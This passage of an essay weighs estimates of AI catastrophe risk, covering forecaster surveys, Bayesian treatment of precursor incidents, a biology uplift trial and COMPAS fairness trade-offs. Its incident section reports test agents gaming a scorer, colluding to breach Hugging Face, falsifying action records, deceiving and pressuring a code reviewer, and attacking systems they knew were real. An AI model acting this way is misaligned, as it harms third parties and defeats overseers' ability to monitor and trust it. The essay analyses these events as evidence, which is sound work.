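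When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of the risk from AI. The question covered only threats to humanity's survival, so we can't tell from their answers how they would have ranked AI catastrophe against wrongful arrests or lost jobs.

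### Later surveys and panels

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each participant got one of three similar questions about extinction, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The first question was how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how probable it was that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause this, and the third added a limit of 100 years to the first. The median answer to the first question, from 1,321 researchers, was 5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

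Estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to almost the same question, asked of the audience at a public event at Harvard before it began. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. AI researchers also choose whether to answer a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite critics who think this biased the AI Impacts results. Knowing how to build AI may not help people much in estimating the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. It also reports expert estimates ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99 per cent to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's figure of effectively zero.

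In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagree, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

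The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a standing panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2 per cent if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The panel also put the chance of a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, at 62 per cent.

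| Exercise | Outcome | By when | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Worried and sceptical groups, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
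| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

The researchers' 5 per cent could be consistent with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, although people often quote them as rival answers to one question. The 5 per cent has no deadline and includes disempowerment, while the 0.38 per cent covers only near-total extinction this century. The large differences between people who answered the same question are harder to reconcile.

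### No data and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

People usually estimate risks by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class is never entirely objective, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. Political events are harder to classify. Greece would have been the first country to leave the euro if it had done so in 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the tournament, argues that a forecaster could still have compared its exit with failed negotiations or with other withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics. For AI, people have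 suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may not include events large enough to support an estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which larger attacks become rarer in a regular pattern. If that pattern continued up to an attack that killed everyone, the chance of extinction through terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. titotal warns against believing this estimate, because the pattern has held over about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the calculation extends it over another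 seven. A slight downward curve in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

A forecaster without a record of similar cases can sometimes deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would make agriculture collapse worldwide. No comparable theory connects today's AI to a catastrophe, which would depend on future inventions and on what governments do.

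Some people have tried to fill the gap by breaking the question into steps. Hadshar sets out an example by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who considers AI systems that can plan and act strategically. By 2070, he estimates, there is a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build them. If so, there is an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to use them, then a 40 per cent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and then a 65 per cent chance that some will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplied together, these give about 14 per cent:

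0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

The breakdown shows where people disagree, but the number for each step is still a judgment. The result would be 4 per cent if all four numbers were 15 percentage points lower, and 33 per cent if they were all 15 points higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates made without data or a theory "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a subjective estimate still needs a basis, even though it lets the forecaster avoid stating one. When they read the reasons tournament participants had written down, they found ordinary speculation, for example that an AI might lower global temperatures to make computers run faster, or might leave people alone because it preferred resources in space. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, as saying that a forecaster must allow for errors in the risk assessment itself. No model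 can give the probability that it is wrong, so the forecaster has to guess this allowance too.

Professional forecasters, who have a stake in the matter, reply that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but one that is harder to check. Numbers also help people learn from events that come before a catastrophe. Suppose Anna puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent and Ben at 0.1 per cent. Anna thinks it 80 per cent likely that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid in the next few years. Ben thinks it 1 per cent likely, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 5 per cent. They now know to watch for such an attack, and in a few years they can see whose forecast of it was closer.

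This is a good defence of putting numbers on unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and they want forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects to inform policy. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper on the institute's expert panel. But they argue that forecasts of extinction have no good basis, and the exchange between Anna and Ben doesn't provide one. Anna and Ben would learn from the attack whose expectations about cyberattacks were better, but they would still have to judge how much to change their estimates of catastrophe.

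### Why a good track record is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is enough reason to trust a forecast of extinction, as it is for unexplained forecasts in many other fields. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would not make us believe it, because skill at predicting elections doesn't imply skill at predicting alien landings. A forecaster can also have a good record despite habitually exaggerating rare dangers, as they show with two imaginary forecasters.

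Two forecasters, F and G, predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she gives 1 per cent even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance, overstating it by a factor of ten thousand. How many of their forecasts would we have to check to be 95 per cent sure of seeing F score better?

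The answer depends on the scoring rule. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The forecasters' methods differ only for events with a true probability below 1 per cent, which are about one event in 100.
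2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly 0.01 under the log score and 0.01², or 0.0001, under the Brier score.
3. Over all events the average advantage is a hundred times smaller, roughly 0.0001 under the log score and 0.000001 under the Brier score.
4. Luck affects the scores far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts typically misses its expected value by √(0.1/*N*).

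F's lead can be detected only when it is much larger than the effect of luck, which is about √(0.1/*N*) for *N* forecasts. With a hundred million forecasts, that effect is about 0.00003, well below the lead of 0.0001. Under the Brier score the lead is a hundred times smaller. Because the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of *N*, detecting the smaller lead takes ten thousand times as many forecasts, or about a trillion.

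Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks from the record. The enormous number of questions required is partly a result of how they designed the test. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the log score. Checking only G's forecasts of 1 per cent would be quicker still. Suppose 300 of them concerned independent events with a true chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if the true chance were 1 per cent, the probability of seeing none would be less than 5 per cent.

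But there are not 300 past events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for this test to be informative about one. The lack of a reference class, rather than the mathematics of scoring, makes track records unhelpful here.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about the long term were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, so the results give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent, over the other.

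### Whether the estimates are too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among others who think so. They write that a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long been interested in extinction risk. A reader commenting below the institute's announcement quotes figures from the tournament report that support part of this. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

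The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. titotal quotes an experiment in which the institute asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was 2 per cent when they answered in percentages. It was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when they saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Experts with settled opinions may be harder to influence than these members of the public. The experiment also doesn't show which answer was distorted, since percentages may raise estimates and the lightning example may lower them.

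Another reason for suspecting inflation is weaker. Under the log score, a forecaster who says an event is impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to report one near the top. More precisely, as they explain in a note, the best report is the probability-weighted mean of the range. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the risk is 0.01 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent, should report about 1 per cent. That may look inflated because she considers 0.01 per cent most likely, but the mean is the correct number to use in an expected-value calculation such as the one for Programme B.

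There is also evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI, at least its rate of progress. For four AI benchmarks in the tournament, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

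The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. A reader fairly cautioned that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three. Still, panel members have been raising their expectations. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' most common expectation for AI's importance in 2040 rose within nine months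 from the technology of a decade to the technology of a century.

These errors have some bearing on catastrophe because the panel's own estimate is five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. Anyone who has been expecting slow progress has a reason to move towards the higher figure. How high that figure should be depends on whether a very capable AI would try to harm people, and whether people would manage to stop it. Programming tests give new scores every few months, so forecasters can correct their predictions about progress, but they can't learn either of these things from the scores.

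The weakness of the high estimates doesn't support a low one either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked them how anyone could be confident of that if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable. Their essay sets aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the ground that advocates of restrictive policies must justify their numbers first. That may be a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about how probable a catastrophe is.

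### Low, unknown or unusable

Critics of these estimates often shift between different conclusions. They may mean that the probability of catastrophe is low, that it is unknown, or that nobody should base decisions on it.

The evidence doesn't establish that the probability of catastrophe is low. The superforecasters' low median estimate for extinction has the same kind of basis as the experts' higher one. Some participants gave low estimates because they expected regulation to succeed, so the superforecasters' median may also depend on precautions that nobody has yet taken. A government that cited such an estimate as a reason not to regulate would undermine one of the assumptions behind it.

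The case for calling the probability unknown is much stronger. Well-informed people gave estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred, they still disagreed after months of discussion, and no track record shows whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in their arguments about induction and deduction. Even if the probability is unknown, new evidence about what AI systems can do may make some values more reasonable than others.

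Whether the probability is unusable is a question about decisions and needs a further argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on grounds of legitimacy that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers it cannot justify to them. Another reader of their essay raised a practical difficulty. To judge a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the risk. With asteroids, the government can start from the risk if nobody does anything. AI has no such starting point, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. This makes the effect of any real Programme B hard to estimate, even if everyone agreed on *p*.

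The funder in the running example can't tell from the record of forecasts whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. The flaws in those forecasts don't give her a rule for choosing without knowing this.

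## What observed AI misbehaviour shows about catastrophe

Evidence about *p* comes from observed AI behaviour as well as from forecasts. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked real organisations or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk of an agent breaking into somebody's computers was "no longer hypothetical". Whether such break-ins make a catastrophe any less speculative is a separate question.

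### A test for precursor evidence

Precursor evidence consists of smaller events or test results that people treat as relevant to the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. An event that resembles the start of a catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming if the event would be just as likely if no catastrophe were coming. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely the observation is in a dangerous world than in a safe one, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being in the dangerous world after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

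Suppose the funder thinks *p* is either 0.1 per cent (the safe world) or 5 per cent (the dangerous world), with even odds. The safe world is not free of accidents. AI systems there still cheat in tests and break into computers, but people nearly always contain the damage. Programme B saves 10 lives in expectation in the safe world and 500 in the dangerous one, so its average is 255. An observation twice as likely in the dangerous world changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and the average becomes:

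2/3 × 500 + 1/3 × 10 ≈ 337

Even an alarming observation leaves the average at 255 if it is equally likely in both worlds. The table also includes a more sceptical funder, who initially puts the probability of being in the dangerous world at only 10 per cent.

| The observation is | Lives saved by B, starting from even odds | Lives saved by B, starting from a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely in the safe world | 173 | 36 |
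| Equally likely in both | 255 | 59 |
| Twice as likely in the dangerous world | 337 | 99 |

The first funder would choose Programme B in every row, because she expects it to save more than the 100 lives that Programme A saves. She would switch to Programme A only after an observation about four and a half times as likely in the safe world as in the other. The sceptic would choose Programme A in every row, though in the last row she is almost at the break-even point.

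### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR, which assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

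The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly expected an automatic scorer to check their methods. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer.

A lot of evidence supports reading this as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, and that its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than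 a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The case for reading the incident as an early loss of control rests more on how the agents behaved than on the break-in itself. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been using the shared channel for some hours soon joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained false entries. People who fear an AI catastrophe have long predicted that AI systems would seek access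 and evade oversight as a means to other goals.

The falsification was less sinister than it may sound. The false entries the investigators found were small tests, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since their target was the scorer. But the investigators had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

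The break-in alone probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because skilled hacking agents given impossible tasks and weak safeguards would probably break into something in either world. The cooperation and the falsified records are stronger evidence, because training in a safe world would probably have made agents more reluctant to do such things. But OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If developers can find and correct errors of this kind, the safe world also explains the behaviour well. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) as of security.

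We would have better evidence if we knew whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether their conduct was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate either question because both were outside the terms they had agreed with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to cover the first question and to establish whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Similar behaviour after a developer had corrected the known causes would be much more likely in the dangerous world.

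### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the models to break into a fictional target and had said they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

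Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than a failure of alignment. The company is judging its own product, but the false instructions support its view. If a model attacks a real company because it was told that everything it could reach was simulated, the attack shows little about what the model would do if it knew the truth.

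Some of the models did have evidence that they were acting on real systems. In all four runs of one test, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Opus 4.7's persistence is somewhat more likely in the dangerous world, and the newest model's restraint is somewhat more likely in the safe one. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

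The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher rate of misbehaviour in a smaller set of tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

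AISI's own choices made such behaviour more likely. It had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Errors in some instructions also made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and some misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI does not yet know how far they treated the situation as fictional. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", because the system grants a wish in a way the person did not want, like a genie in a story. That description fits both worlds, and it leaves open whether developers can train systems to behave better before they become more powerful.

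Unlike most reports of AI harm, these disclosures give rates. Anthropic found a breach in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The large difference reflects how each organisation set up and selected its tests, so neither figure is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

The three disclosures also overlap as evidence. All three involved hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and Mythos 5 took part in two of them, so anyone who had learned of the first incident should have found the others less surprising, whichever world we are in. If the disclosures were independent and each were twice as likely in the dangerous world, their combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and Programme B's average would rise from 255 to about 446 lives. Because they overlap, the ratio is probably well below 8.

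### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

These incidents provide no evidence about the other route to catastrophe that Swoboda and colleagues describe, in which AI gives a small group the knowledge to make a dangerous pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested an early part of that route. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it together with leading AI models whose safety filters were off.

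Such models had outscored experts in written tests of biological knowledge. In a forecasting study accompanying the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

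The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed an important effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if it tripled them.

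These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a trial finds no significant benefit about 95 per cent of the time if AI makes no difference. If AI doubles novices' odds of success, this trial would find none 64 per cent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds (0.95 ÷ 0.64). Even if the dangerous world were simply the one in which AI doubled these odds, the result would lower Programme B's average only from 255 to 206 lives. The true effect on *p* should be smaller, since a catastrophe does not depend on whether the AI models of 2025 could help novices.

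Other results from the trial hint at a modest benefit. When the researchers combined all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Newer models may help more, as may people who are better at using them. But a real attempt would be harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial is reasonable evidence that high scores in written tests do not yet translate into practical skill, but weak evidence about what later models will make possible.

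### From small incidents to a catastrophe

Even a favourable likelihood ratio does not tell us how high *p* is. Going from a data breach to millions of deaths requires a model of what would happen in between, like the one astronomers have for asteroids. A model for loss of control might have four steps:

1. Agents keep a hidden presence in a developer's computers after their tasks end.
2. They defeat the systems meant to detect it.
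3. People continue to give them work, computing power and better models.
4. They gain control of something with which they can kill or disempower a very large number of people.

The incidents bear mainly on the first two steps. Suppose someone gives the steps probabilities of 10, 20, 20 and 25 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Their product, *p*, is 0.1 per cent. If the incidents made her certain of the first step but didn't change her other numbers, *p* would rise tenfold but only reach 1 per cent, the break-even point. Someone who already thought the later steps likely would end up far above it. The same incidents can therefore justify large changes in both people's estimates and still leave them far apart.

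The incidents are also limited evidence about the second step, because several protections against such behaviour were not running. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood, and future agents might hide their activity better.

Assessments of current models are less alarming than the incidents themselves. The advocacy group Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR did not think current agents could take over directly, since they lacked the judgment and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July 2026 models was low, though METR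 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The value of *p* could still be much higher, because it also covers later models.

### Precursors as documented harms

The incidents also harmed people and organisations directly. Agents took private data and passwords from Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models reached a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the same monitor that lists wrongful arrests, attributes the unauthorised access directly to malfunctioning AI systems. Few documented harms have better evidence of causation, because the developers hold detailed records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

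The same event can therefore be both a documented harm and precursor evidence. This complicates the argument from firmer evidence, which treats preventing present harms and preventing catastrophe as separate uses of a budget. Better containment of agents would prevent break-ins like those that have already happened, and it might also lower *p*. If Programme B consisted of such work, and preventing the break-ins were worth as much as saving 20 lives, it would need to save only 80 more in expectation to match Programme A, so its break-even probability would fall from 1 to 0.8 per cent. A programme against engineered pathogens would not prevent such break-ins, so its value would still depend entirely on the uncertain probability.

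## Whether well-measured harms are easier to remedy

The running example has so far assumed that Programme A's remedy is certain to work. But any measure against wrongful arrests or false debts might fail, as might containment of AI agents to prevent break-ins. The assumption needs checking because one defence of premise 3 is that well-studied harms are more tractable, meaning that a given amount of effort does more good.

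### Knowing the harm and knowing the remedy

Evidence about a harm can show that it happens, what causes it, or that a particular remedy reduces it. Only evidence about a remedy bears directly on how easy the harm is to remedy. Doctors have diagnosed Alzheimer's disease and counted its victims for decades without being able to cure it. By contrast, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, nearly two centuries before anyone identified vitamin C.

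Richards and colleagues move quickly from documented harms to proposed solutions. For surveillance by face recognition and for fake images, they cite the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of recommendations from the World Economic Forum. They describe both as calls to action, but a call to action isn't evidence that following it would reduce the harm. They are more convincing when they say that predicting how a superintelligent AI might manipulate people gives regulators nothing concrete to do.

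Suppose Programme A's remedy has a 30 per cent chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing. It saves 0.3 × 100 = 30 lives in expectation. Programme B still saves 10,000 × *p*, so the break-even probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. But Programme B's effect is also an assumption, and the funder should multiply it by its own chance of working.

| Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Break-even *p* |
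|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 1% |

If both programmes have the same chance of working, the result of the original comparison does not change. Good evidence about a harm therefore favours Programme A on grounds of tractability only if it gives A's remedy a better chance of working than B's.

### When the cause points to the remedy

Sometimes the cause of a harm makes the remedy obvious. Robodebt's false debts came from income averaging, so the government could stop creating them by dropping that calculation. A single worked example shows the error, so nobody had to count the wrongful debts to find the remedy. The count was useful for other purposes, such as deciding how much money to refund.

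The American health-care algorithm is a slightly harder case. It was biased because it used costs as a stand-in for medical need, so the natural remedy is to retrain it to predict illness. Anyone with the medical records that revealed the bias can compare the old and new versions on the same patients before a hospital relies on the new one. The comparison would show whether more of the sickest people get a place in the programme, but finding out whether they become healthier would take a longer study.

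The argument from tractability works well in both cases, but the harm is tractable because people understand its mechanism and someone can change it, not because it is well measured. With wrongful arrests, the mechanism includes the software, the detectives and the witnesses, and a police chief could not tell from better counts of the victims which of these to change first.

### A measured disparity without an agreed remedy

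American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained its scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS had rated as higher risk 45 per cent of the black defendants who were not arrested again (805 of 1,795), compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants who were not (349 of 1,488).

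Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, since roughly 60 per cent of the people who received one reoffended. ProPublica agreed with that figure, having reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) that the program's predictions were right for 63 per cent of black and 59 per cent of white defendants. The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality matters. A judge wants a rating to mean the same thing whoever receives it, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a high rating.

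Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to the program could have satisfied both sides. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let *v* be the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, is then:

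*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ. In the Broward County data, *b* was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The table uses rounder numbers, with 1,000 defendants in each group. Its last column shows what happens if the program gives Group Y the same error rates as Group X.

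| | Group X | Group Y, ratings equally reliable | Group Y, error rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Rated high risk, reoffend | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Rated high risk, do not reoffend | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| High-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 27% | 40% |

In the middle column, an innocent member of Group X is more likely to get a high rating than an innocent member of Group Y. That difference disappears in the last column because 80 more people in Group Y are wrongly labelled. A high rating then means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other.

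In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Such a score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group who receive a score of 30 per cent reoffend. A calibrated score can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The theorem also applies to human judges, so giving up the software would not avoid the conflict.

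Later work has made the result look less restrictive. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found that many models can meet the conflicting criteria together if a small gap is allowed on each. In the table's example, if the program rated 462 people in Group Y as high risk, 264 of them correctly, there would be gaps of between 3 and 7 percentage points on all three measures, instead of a single gap of 13 points. But it would also wrongly label 38 more people than in the middle column, and some would not call that a remedy. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves mathematically that a rule can exist that removes the conflict if people change their behaviour in response to it, but no court has tried such a rule.

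More data would help only a little. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, but correcting it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), calibration still has the strongest claim to be a requirement of fairness, but the usual argument for it, that it makes scores mean the same for everyone, is mistaken because each person belongs to many groups at once.

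Changing what courts do with the scores may be more promising. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to allocate help rather than punishment. If a high rating led to a place in a drug treatment programme instead of a longer stay in jail, a false positive would harm the defendant much less, and the difference in error rates would matter less too. But the statistics on COMPAS do not show whether courts should make this change, which is a decision about criminal justice.

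### New York's bias audit law

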